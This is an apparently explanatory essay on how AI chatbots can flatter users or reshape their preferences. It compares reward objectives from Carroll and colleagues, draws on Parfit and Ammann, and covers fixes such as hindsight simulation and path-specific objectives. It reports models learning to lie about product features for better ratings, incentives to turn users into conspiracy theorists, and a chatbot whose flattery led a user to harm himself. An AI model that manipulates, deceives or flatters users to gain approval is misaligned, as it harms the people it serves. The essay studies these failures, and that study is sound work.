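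Her preferences tonight don't settle the question either, because she may want to hear yes now but want to stay close to her sister on calmer days. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem mathematically and compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count.

### A decision problem in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a reward function *R(s, a, s′)*, which never changes, scores the step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total score.

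Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, *θ*. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R_θ(s, a, s′)*, which scores a step as the person would judge it in that state. A transition rule,

*T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)*,

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person, given the present ones and the system's action. One reply can therefore change both whether the woman phones her sister and how she judges the call.

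A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy has the highest expected value of *Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})* for every *θ* that the person could reach. This means that the possible versions of her don't all favour the same behaviour. If they did, her changes of mind wouldn't affect which policy to choose.

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what she would have been like otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy *π* with an inaction policy, *π_noop*, which always does nothing. A policy influences the person if

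*P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)*,

which means that her cognitive state has different chances of developing in particular ways over *H* steps than it would have if the system did nothing. An influence incentive, in these terms, exists when every best-scoring policy has such an effect, and side effects count. If a developer rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, that would be an influence incentive too.

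Carroll and colleagues argue that a developer who treats the person's state as one more part of the world and uses a single reward function must still decide which version of the person scores each step. The mathematics doesn't determine this choice, but once someone has made it, the problem does reduce to an ordinary one.

Changes of judgement are easier to deal with when they come from learning more. If the woman learns that a cancelled train made her sister late, she will judge the dinner differently. Carroll and colleagues think that such changes of belief generally shouldn't count as changes in what a person wants, although current methods of learning from feedback can't cleanly separate the two. A developer could try to score everything as the person would if her beliefs were true, which would stop a system from gaining by deceiving her. That wouldn't help with the two futures above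 if the women in them agree on the facts and differ in how much they care about family.

### The man who comes to like conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state.

| Who judges | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
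| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

(The values for doing nothing come from a later example about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

An apparently fair rule is to let Bob judge each step as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*:

*U = Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})*

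The first push costs 100, because natural Bob judges it. Each later one earns 100, because the conspiracy theorist judges it. Over *H* steps, the total is

*−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200*

Doing nothing earns 10 per step. With two steps, pushing Bob toward conspiracy theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three steps, pushing him earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. With three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, although natural Bob would object to every step.

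Giving Bob a first score lower than −100, to reflect a stronger objection, would only delay the result. At −1,000, the push still beats inaction once there are 13 steps. Natural Bob could make his objection grow with the number of steps, but the conspiracy theorist could inflate his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which is hard to justify when they disagree about almost everything relevant.

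One can also resist the result by denying that the later points count in favour of the push. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes views that favour satisfying the preferences people have but are neutral about creating new preferences to satisfy. On such a view, the conspiracy theorist's enjoyment is no reason to create him. This protects Bob before the first push but much less after it, because by then he has the new preference and the view favours satisfying it. A chatbot that takes up the woman's case on the fortieth evening would also be acting after the new preference had formed.

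### One version of the person as the judge

If the trouble is that Bob's judgement changes, a developer could fix it at the start. *Initial reward* scores every step by the first cognitive state:

*U = Σ_t R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})*

If Bob starts in his natural state, the system does nothing. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he then drifts back to his natural state by chance, the system will pull him out again, because the preferences he has in that state don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought and then encourages those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. Asking users about their preferences again from time to time may not help, since someone the system has kept in one state may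 repeat his earlier wishes.

Scoring a system by the user's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that it will leave him unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant could persuade him to become one, but he would then hate it. Scoring by his initial preferences favours persuading him and then keeping him a poet, even though by then he rates each further step at −10.

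Both real-time and initial reward also give a robot helper bad incentives in the paper's cooking game. A player's preference *θ* ranges from 0, for someone who enjoys only carrying plates, to 1, for someone who enjoys only carrying onions. Doing a job makes the player like it more. Carrying an onion changes *θ* to (1 + *θ*)/2, and carrying a plate changes it to *θ*/2. Each dish takes three onions and one plate, so an onion lover can enjoy more of the work. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the plates until the player starts carrying onions and learns to like it. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to stop someone who likes plates from ever carrying an onion.

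*Final reward* hands the whole judgement to the last version of the person:

*U = Σ_t R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})*

People often judge better in hindsight, but final reward also lets the system earn approval by changing the person who looks back. The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if there is only one step, because he then rates that step at +100, while an uninfluenced Bob would have rated inaction at +10. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to final reward, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

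*Derek Parfit's Reasons and Persons* (2020), a critical introduction edited by Andrea Sauchelli, summarises Parfit as denying that a person's actual preferences should determine how well her life would have gone in other circumstances. If the woman breaks with her sister and is glad, her gladness is evidence about the life she has, but much weaker evidence about the life in which they made up, because she would have had different preferences in that life.

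### Judging by what would have happened anyway

Another group of rules looks to the course a person would have taken without the system. The simulated recommenders in the earlier section used rough stand-ins for this. *Natural shifts reward* scores each step as follows:

*U = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})*

At each step, the formula averages the judgements the person would make in each cognitive state they might have been in if the system had done nothing, weighted by the probability of that state. Without the system's influence, Bob would have stayed as he was, so his existing preferences count and the system leaves him alone. Unlike initial reward, this rule also lets people outgrow their first preferences.

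But the natural course can be a bad one. Suppose that the woman would have grown more bitter every month without a chatbot. The rule would then score the chatbot's replies as the bitter woman would judge them, and a reply could lose points for helping her towards a kinder view. The rule also does not prevent influence. Left alone, Derek would still have wanted to be a poet, so the system is still judged by that Derek and still pushes him into poetry.

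*Constrained real-time reward* closes that gap by maximising the person's satisfaction at each step, using only policies that leave the natural course unchanged. In most of the paper's examples, only inaction qualifies. A chatbot under this rule could perhaps convert units or fix a formula, but its advice wouldn't be much use because it could never change how anyone thinks.

The last rule in this group accepts influence if every version of the person would accept it. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

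*EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ*,

where *EU_θ* is the expected total score by the judgement of *θ*. In words, everyone the person could become must find the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, their *ParetoUD* objective picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version of the person without making things worse for another. This could permit a good teacher's influence, since both the beginner and the expert may welcome it. It forbids the push on Bob, because natural Bob rates showing him a conspiracy theory 110 points below doing nothing.

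The drawback of this approach is that it makes the system cautious, because any version of the person it could bring about can rule out a reply, even a version that only manipulation could produce. A more persuasive system can bring about more states of mind, so it may have to satisfy more versions of the person and find fewer replies that all of them accept.

The last two rules in the comparison are *myopic reward* and *privileged reward*. Myopic reward counts only the current step, as the person judges it at the time. Privileged reward treats one set of preferences as correct throughout, such as what the person would want if she were fully informed and calm. Nobody can put her in that condition and ask her, so someone else has to estimate what she would want.

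| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The system turns him, from three steps on | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The last version | The system turns him, even with one step | Licenses any manipulation that wins approval afterwards |
| Initial reward | The first version | Depends on how he starts | Locks people in, or pushes them into lives they will hate |
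| Natural shifts reward | The versions that would have existed under inaction | The system leaves him alone | Can't credit improvement on the natural course, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | The system leaves him alone | Rules out most useful help |
| Myopic reward | The present version, for one step | Depends on his present state | Still allows influence that pays at once, and makes systems less capable |
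| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has chosen | Depends on the choice | Requires a contestable choice, and can still move people away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version, compared with inaction | The system leaves him alone | May permit nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, and they chose the scores and the labels of "desirable" and "undesirable" themselves, as they acknowledge. A single example can prove that an objective can fail, but it is little evidence of how often the objective would fail with real users, most of whose questions don't involve a conflict between their preferences at different times.

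### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers disagree about how far ahead an AI system should optimise. Some recommend a short horizon to remove the incentive to influence people, while others have found cases in which a longer one helps. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two positions by separating three effects.

A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty conversations to change someone's politics, training that counts rewards over only ten conversations can't reward the system for doing so, though it can still reward any influence that takes ten conversations or fewer.

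A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for its initial loss. In Bob's case, the first push loses 110 points compared with inaction and each later step gains 90, so it takes two later steps to make up the loss. The paper proves a more general result for real-time reward when the person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after changing. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. This holds however large the initial loss is, because the loss happens once and the gain recurs.

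The third effect works the other way, as clickbait shows. A sensational headline gets a high score at once, but it disappoints the user, who then trusts the recommendations less and gives lower scores later. A system with a one-step horizon always picks clickbait. With a long enough horizon, it picks ordinary news because it also takes those lower scores into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Even with a long horizon, the best policy in their example serves clickbait at the last step, when there are no later scores to lower.

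The benefit of making a chatbot look further ahead depends on whether the harm ever lowers its score. A longer horizon makes flattery score worse if the woman notices after a month that the answer is always yes and stops trusting the chatbot, but better if she becomes more certain and more attached to it. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily could therefore discourage flattery or encourage it.

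### Whether inaction is a sensible baseline for a chatbot

Several of these definitions require comparing the system with inaction, which is awkward to do for a recommender. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction because a site ranking by upvotes would show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

Inaction is even harder to define for a chatbot, because the user has asked a question. If the woman writes "Was I wrong to leave?" and receives no reply, she may take the silence as disapproval or as a fault in the app. She may take a refusal as a sign that the subject is shameful. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that even a neutral reply may sound like approval. Inaction could also mean that the chatbot doesn't exist, in which case she might ask a friend, search the web or drop the question.

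These possibilities can lead to opposite answers. In the invented numbers below, she could be in either of two states of mind.

| Reply | By her angry judgement tonight | By her judgement if she softens |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Plain agreement | +3 | −4 |
| Agreement with one question | +2 | +3 |

The rule is that both versions of her must find a reply at least as good as the baseline. If the baseline is refusal, plain agreement fails because the softened woman rates it below refusal, but agreement with one question passes. Without the chatbot, though, she might have called a friend who always agrees with her, which would make plain agreement the baseline. Agreement with one question and refusal would then both fail, because tonight she would prefer plain agreement to either. Only plain agreement would pass, so a rule designed to prevent harmful influence would require the flattering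 reply.

The starting date matters too. If inaction means the chatbot stops tonight, thirty-nine evenings of agreement may already have changed the woman before the comparison begins. If it means she never had a chatbot, someone has to work out what she would have been like since January without one, and no chat log contains that information.

Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argue that developers should be more cautious about influence in the cases where defining it is hardest. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a chatbot decide what to write. The comparison with inaction is more useful to researchers, who can choose a baseline and state it, as they did in the experiments on agreeable chatbots.

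### The same numbers with the opposite verdict

Most readers probably think the system should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once a nudge has energised her, she rates further nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100.

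Diana's case is mathematically the same as Bob's, but many people would favour the influence here, or at least hesitate. A rule that uses only these scores and probabilities has to treat the two cases alike, so if it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no such rule can get both right.

One reply is that the scores would differ if the description were fuller and recorded, for example, that exercise is healthy or that Diana joined the programme voluntarily. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that a developer could elicit everything relevant and turn it into scores. They also point out that Diana may be entitled to her evening on the sofa, which raises the issue of paternalism. Comparing the two cases does help to narrow down what is missing. We judge Bob and Diana differently partly because of what each comes to value and partly because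 of how the change happens.

### Parfit on past and future desires

Philosophers argued over conflicts between a person's earlier and later wishes long before AI could cause them. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, so he pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then a new passion replaces these desires, and Parfit asks whether he still has a reason to pay.

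He wanted Venice to be saved even if he later lost interest, so his old desires were not *conditional on their own persistence*. Someone who wants to swim this afternoon, by contrast, wants to only if she still feels like it by then. If all the desires of a life count, weighted only by strength and duration, fifty years of caring about Venice may outweigh whatever he wants in the few years he has left. He would then be irrational to stop paying for something that no longer matters to him. Parfit's own wish to be a poet, which lasted from the age of 7 to 24, presents the same difficulty. He never decided that poetry was less worthwhile, yet he thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that the old wish gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

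This counts against scoring by the initial self, which gives all the weight to the old desires. The distinction between the two kinds of desire is still useful for a chatbot. "I want you to back me up" probably lapses when the mood does, unlike "I want to stay close to my sister, even if I stop feeling like it." A stored note that only lists what a user wants wouldn't show which kind of desire each one is.

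Future desires raise the same problem. Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel the case of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Parfit argues that the man can't reasonably give his future values equal weight now if he believes they are worthless. If he expects to grow wiser, he should give his later values more weight, though if he can already see that a particular later view will be better justified, he has in effect adopted it. If he expects his ideals to decay, he should trust his earlier ones.

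A sceptic can object that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. Parfit takes this seriously, and notes that the argument would support giving equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, not just to one's own past and future values. A chatbot would then have to consider the sister's values as well as the woman's, which none of the eight objectives does.

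Bricker, in *Prudence*, describes the underlying difficulty as finding a person's concept of the good when her concepts at different times may conflict radically. He adds that our notion of prudence, which evaluates a person over her whole life, requires that this be possible. That is a reason to keep looking for a method, but it doesn't provide one.

### When someone asks to be held to an earlier wish

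Sometimes a person foresees the conflict and tries to settle it in advance. Parfit's best-known case of this kind is a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her, and to regard a husband who has lost his ideals as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it.

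Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly feel bound to the young man she married and unable to be released by his older self. But the opposite view is also strong, because most of us believe that the person to whom we made a promise can release us while his judgement is sound. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. However, a later request doesn't override an earlier one when the person's judgement is clouded. Someone who asks a friend never to give her cigarettes doesn't cancel that request by begging for one, and Odysseus had good reason to have his crew ignore him while the Sirens sang.

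In a modern version from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. On the usual view of promises, the assistant should find out whether this is a craving or a considered change of mind. That is hard to judge from a short message, but easier than ranking two whole sets of values.

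In Parfit's example, the wife did nothing to weaken her husband's ideals, whereas a chatbot may have helped change its user's preferences. If the wife had spent years talking her husband out of his ideals, her claim that he had freely released her would be much less convincing. Similarly, suppose the woman tells her chatbot in January never to help her cut off her sister, then asks for exactly that help in March. Her new request carries less authority if it came from forty evenings of the chatbot agreeing with her than if it came from a long talk with her sister.

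### Whether the change was legitimate

Nora Ammann focuses mainly on how a change in values comes about. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, and in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she starts from the premises that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

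The second half of that conclusion rules out simply preserving everyone's values as they are. A chatbot that kept the woman as angry as she was in January would wrong her if she would otherwise have thought the matter over and forgiven her sister. Initial reward has this problem. Final reward conflicts with the first half of the conclusion, because it doesn't take into account how the system obtained the last version's approval.

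The hard part is saying what makes a change legitimate. A natural proposal is self-determination, meaning that the person steers the change herself, for instance by reflecting on new information, and can stop or reverse it. This explains much of the difference between learning and manipulation, but it doesn't resolve the Russian's case, because both the young man who binds himself and his older self who wants to be free are trying to determine their own lives.

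In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot could mislead a careful reasoner by choosing which true facts to report. Each step would look like ordinary learning, so a test of legitimacy has to cover the whole pattern of replies, including what the chatbot left out.

Developers using Ammann's approach would also have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and their decision would reflect values that users may not share. Privileged reward openly involves a value judgment too, but about which life the woman ought to want rather than how a chatbot may affect what she wants. People who disagree about families may still agree that nobody should change her mind by wearing her down.

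This shift also has a practical advantage, because a chatbot can't know how things will turn out for the woman by next summer, but it may be able to check its context for what it has told her, whether it gave her reasons, and whether it mentioned that it had heard only one side. By that standard, forty evenings of automatic agreement would be suspect even if she ended up happy without her sister, and so would forty evenings of asking the same leading question until she gave in and made the call.

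## Training and prompting models to weigh later effects

A developer who wants the woman's chatbot to serve her well over months has two opposed strategies. One is to count later effects, so that agreeing with her scores worse if it estranges her from her sister. The other is to make sure the model isn't rewarded for changing her, and otherwise leave her future out of the calculation. Researchers have tested both, though mostly on simulated users.

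### Rating advice after its outcome

Someone who rates advice straight after reading it is partly rating her own forecast of how it will turn out, and the advice may have shaped that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which postpones the rating:

1. A real or simulated user talks with the chatbot.
2. The user decides what to do, such as which television to buy.
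3. A language model, acting as a *world model*, simulates what happens next, for instance whether the television has the screen the user needed.
4. An evaluator, who can be a person or another language model, sees the outcome and only then gives feedback.
5. Training makes the replies with better feedback more likely.

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating what a conversation was worth to the user. Let *s* be the true state of the world, *θ* what she wants, and *EU(s; θ)* the benefit she can expect from her later choices:

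*Foresight value = E[EU(s; θ)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation*

*Hindsight value = E[EU(s; θ)], with s drawn from the world model*

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K screen and the shop has none. In simplified numbers, a purchase that meets her need is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely tells her that a television has 8K and she becomes 90% sure of it, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is the foresight value. An honest reply leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so training on foresight favours the lie. A world model with the correct specifications gives the lie a value of −1. Even a poor one that puts only a 70% probability on the screen not being 8K gives it 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is still lower than the value of the honest reply. The chatbot can't make the world model's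 estimate more optimistic by talking to the customer, although the estimate can still be wrong.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could see a table of features for three products, but the simulated customer had to ask about them. The customer's real benefit was −1 if the purchase failed their requirement, and otherwise the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their real benefit fell below zero. The model learned, for example, to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. With feedback after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real benefit both rose. Delayed feedback had the same advantage in tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice.

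Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained versions of Llama‑3‑8B. Participants received a requirement, chose what to ask, and read replies that the model had written in advance. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
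|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is good evidence that the method helps real people avoid bad purchases, although the training feedback came from a language model.

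The benefit carried over only partly to other tasks. On a general benchmark, the shopping-trained model scored 0.50 for avoiding invented information, up from 0.44 before training. Learning not to lie about products apparently does little to stop a model from agreeing with people's opinions. The model's sycophancy score fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%, while immediate feedback raised it to 70.0%.

### When the outcome includes a changed person

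Liang and colleagues use the same *θ*, which represents what the user wants, in both of their formulas. They therefore assume that a conversation can change what the user believes but not what she wants. This is reasonable for buying a television, since someone who needs an 8K screen before the purchase probably still needs one afterwards. But it means that the method corrects false expectations without protecting against preferences that the chatbot itself has induced.

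If the woman breaks with her sister and is glad, an evaluator playing her after the break will approve of the advice that led to it. Simulating the outcome doesn't settle whether it should be rated from her perspective before the advice or after the break.

Family advice also makes it hard to keep the world model independent of the conversation, and the chatbot can game the world model without that independence. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. In the shop example, that still leaves a table of features. In the woman's case, almost all the available information about her sister comes from her own messages. Without those messages, the world model simulates an average sister, but including them makes it simulate the sister she describes, and the chatbot has partly shaped that description over forty evenings of agreement. Deleting only the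 chatbot's replies wouldn't fully solve this, because they influenced her later messages.

A developer could instead simulate several sisters who all fit the woman's account, including a malicious one and one whose train was late, and reward replies that turn out reasonably well with all of them. The model would then at least not be trained as if her account were the only possibility.

Chandra and colleagues simulated flattery that relies on the selective use of true facts, which a ban on false statements doesn't catch. Hindsight does help with this kind of flattery, because an evaluator who sees that a user ended up worse off can mark down the reply even if every sentence in it was true.

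The world model predicts later effects during training, so the deployed model does not have to. The shopping chatbot may have learned only to tell customers when a product lacks a feature, which could improve its advice without any forecast about the individual customer.

### Rewards over many turns, and well-being as a target

The benefit in Liang and colleagues' formulas is a sum over later steps:

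*U = Σ_t γ^t · r_t*

Here *r_t* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value when *γ* = 0.9 and about 90% when *γ* = 0.99. A developer could use this kind of sum to train a chatbot on a whole conversation or months of conversations.

Rewarding a model over a longer horizon discourages harm only if the harm lowers the score. When Williams and colleagues rewarded whole chats in which simulated users took a risky action and enjoyed it, the model learned to leave out the action's drawbacks. An obvious idea is therefore to score the user's well-being instead of her approval.

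The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some idea of how that would work, although they didn't train a model on the results. If a developer picked one person at random from the agreeable group and one from the neutral group, the person with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied with their social life only about 56% of the time, assuming the answers follow a bell curve. Training can average over many noisy labels, so these could still be useful. But unlike a thumbs-up, which arrives within seconds and applies to a particular reply, each label would take three weeks to collect and would cover at least 84 turns of conversation, without showing which turns caused the harm.

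Measuring well-being looks more practical as a test before launch. A developer would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two versions of a chatbot, by the usual statistical standard. A large company could afford that for a major release, but not for every small change to a model.

There may also be little improvement to detect. People readily follow personal advice from AI but are no better off for it, according to the title of a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026). If ordinary advice hardly affects well-being, scores for different replies will mostly reflect other influences, such as work and sleep.

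Training hard on reported well-being could also make the reports a less reliable measure of well-being. The woman might report a better social life because she and her sister have made up, or because the chatbot has persuaded her to expect less of other people. A developer would need a measure that distinguishes the two, even if it trained this way only for users who had asked for it.

### Choosing among candidate answers

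Instead of changing the rewards, a developer can have the model write several answers and pick one by its predicted effect on the user. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built such a system from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. It receives the conversation and a structured description of the user, including her goals, boundaries and vulnerability. One component estimates how vulnerable she is, and the system uses the estimate to make one of its five candidate answers more cautious. Four small evaluator models then score every candidate, and the system selects the one with the highest total:

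*U = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness*

If the woman asks for the fortieth time whether she was right, a reply that reassures her and invites her back tomorrow should score badly on dependency. A reply that frightens her into calling her sister should score badly on coercion, which has the largest weight.

On 200 invented conversations, selection raised the average total from 0.162 to 0.412. The component scores show where the gain came from.

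| | Ordinary model | With selection | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3.791 | 3.811 | 0.020 |
| Dependency | 2.327 | 2.301 | 0.026 |
| Coercion | 2.053 | 1.891 | 0.203 |
| Supportiveness | 3.615 | 3.615 | 0 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from less coercive wording. Dependency hardly changed, although it matters most for someone who comes back every evening. A version of the model trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers scored about the same on dependency (2.299) and reached a total of 0.342, without writing five answers each time.

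Selection without the cautious candidate scored 0.025, which is puzzling because it is worse than the ordinary model. A selector that could choose the ordinary model's answer shouldn't do worse than that answer on the measure it selects by, so the candidates or the safety limit must have differed.

The evidence from people is very thin. One person compared answers to 24 selected examples and preferred the system's answer in 14 of them. Someone choosing at random would prefer it in 14 or more about 27% of the time. Nobody seeking help used the selection system, and Manir and Oates ran only the ordinary model on ten real emotional-support conversations, to check the evaluators.

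In this design, the predicted dependency score can change which candidate reply the system chooses. But the evaluators learned from labels on invented dialogues, so they predict how a rubric would grade a reply, not how dependent a user would become. Researchers could instead train the dependency score on data from trials like the three-week one, which show which users shifted towards taking their problems to an AI.

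### Removing the gain from changing the user

The opposite strategy avoids deciding what a user ought to want, because that is difficult. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They suggest political beliefs as an example, and the woman's view of her sister would be another. They try to train a system that has no reason to control such views, rather than reward it for producing the right ones.

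A small causal diagram shows the idea. Each arrow means that one thing affects another:

*answer → what she knows → rating*

*answer → her attitude to her sister → rating*

The chatbot can earn a better rating by giving her useful information or by changing her attitude so that later agreement pleases her more. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over her attitude if a path of arrows leads from its action through her attitude to its reward. Their remedy is to calculate the reward as if the arrow from the answer to her attitude didn't exist. (The full version also cuts the indirect route, in which new information changes her attitude.)

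To do this, the developer picks a default answer *ā* and estimates the attitude *Z_ā* that she would have after it. Training then scores every other answer *a* by

*U(a, Z_ā)* instead of *U(a, Z_a)*,

where *Z_a* is the attitude that answer *a* would really produce. In the invented numbers below, the default is to agree and ask one question.

| Answer | Rating tonight | Later ratings, with the attitude this answer produces | Later ratings, with the default attitude | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
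|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 5 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Agreement with one question | 6 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary training over this horizon favors plain agreement because agreement makes the woman easier to please later. The path-specific objective doesn't count that effect, so the question scores higher.

But suppose she would rate plain agreement at 8 tonight instead of 5. Its path-specific total rises to 12, and the system picks it. She hardens against her sister as much as before, but the calculation ignores changes in her attitude, good or bad. The system could therefore go on agreeing while she cut off one relative after another, as long as each answer pleased her at the time. It would also get no credit for a reply that helped her to soften.

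Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their system may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. They therefore also require the state to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people think critically and hear from many sides. A user's beliefs about her sister are much less likely to be stable if she discusses them only with a chatbot.

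Removing the incentive to change users also wouldn't remove sycophancy that comes from elsewhere. A model can learn to agree from example responses, as the small models Yang and colleagues studied largely did, without ever being rewarded for changing a user.

The method needs a default answer, and choosing one raises the same difficulties as defining inaction for a chatbot. It also needs quantities that are hard to measure. To fill in the third column of numbers for plain agreement, a developer would have to know how the woman would rate later replies if she had received plain agreement but her attitude had developed as if she had received the question. No experiment can put her in both conditions. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't determine these values for effects beyond a single step, so the developer has to rely on a causal model of the user. The method therefore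 still depends on predicting how answers change people, even though it avoids deciding what they should want. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' work, not on people.

### Rewording the message

Prompting a model takes far fewer resources than training it further, and the obvious prompt tells the model not to be sycophantic. Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared that instruction with a change to the user's message. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some were plain claims, and others began with phrases like "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT‑4o, GPT‑5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to the statements, and two language models scored each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

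Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Statements produced more, particularly when they expressed a belief or conviction and when the speaker was "I" instead of "the user". The paper puts the gap between questions and statements at 24 percentage points. On a scale of 15 that would be 3.6 points, which is hard to square with a median score of 1, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than this figure. (The scores counted flattery as well as agreement. In everyday use, questions attract some of that too, since many chatbots call even a silly question excellent, as Coirault (2026) remarks in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*)

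The researchers then tested several treatments of the statements, using a statistical model to estimate the odds that a reply would score above any given level of sycophancy. Compared with no treatment, telling the model not to be sycophantic cut those odds by about 46%. Having the model restate the statement as a question before answering cut them by about 62%. Having a separate model restate it, so that the answering model received only the question, cut them by about 81%.

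These were single replies to artificial messages, with no human participants. The method would be harder to apply to the woman's messages because she already asks a question. The posts in Jain and colleagues' advice test also asked questions, and the models still often sided with the poster. The one-sided story before her question would have to change too, and a model that rewrote it might remove important details, such as a history of violence. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewording could subtly change what a user means.

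Dubois and colleagues also suggest that users phrase their own messages more carefully. This is good advice for users who still have doubts, but noticing the flattery may not be enough to protect them. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who first used a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He recognised that the chatbot was flattering him but still followed its advice to take more ketamine and cut off his family.

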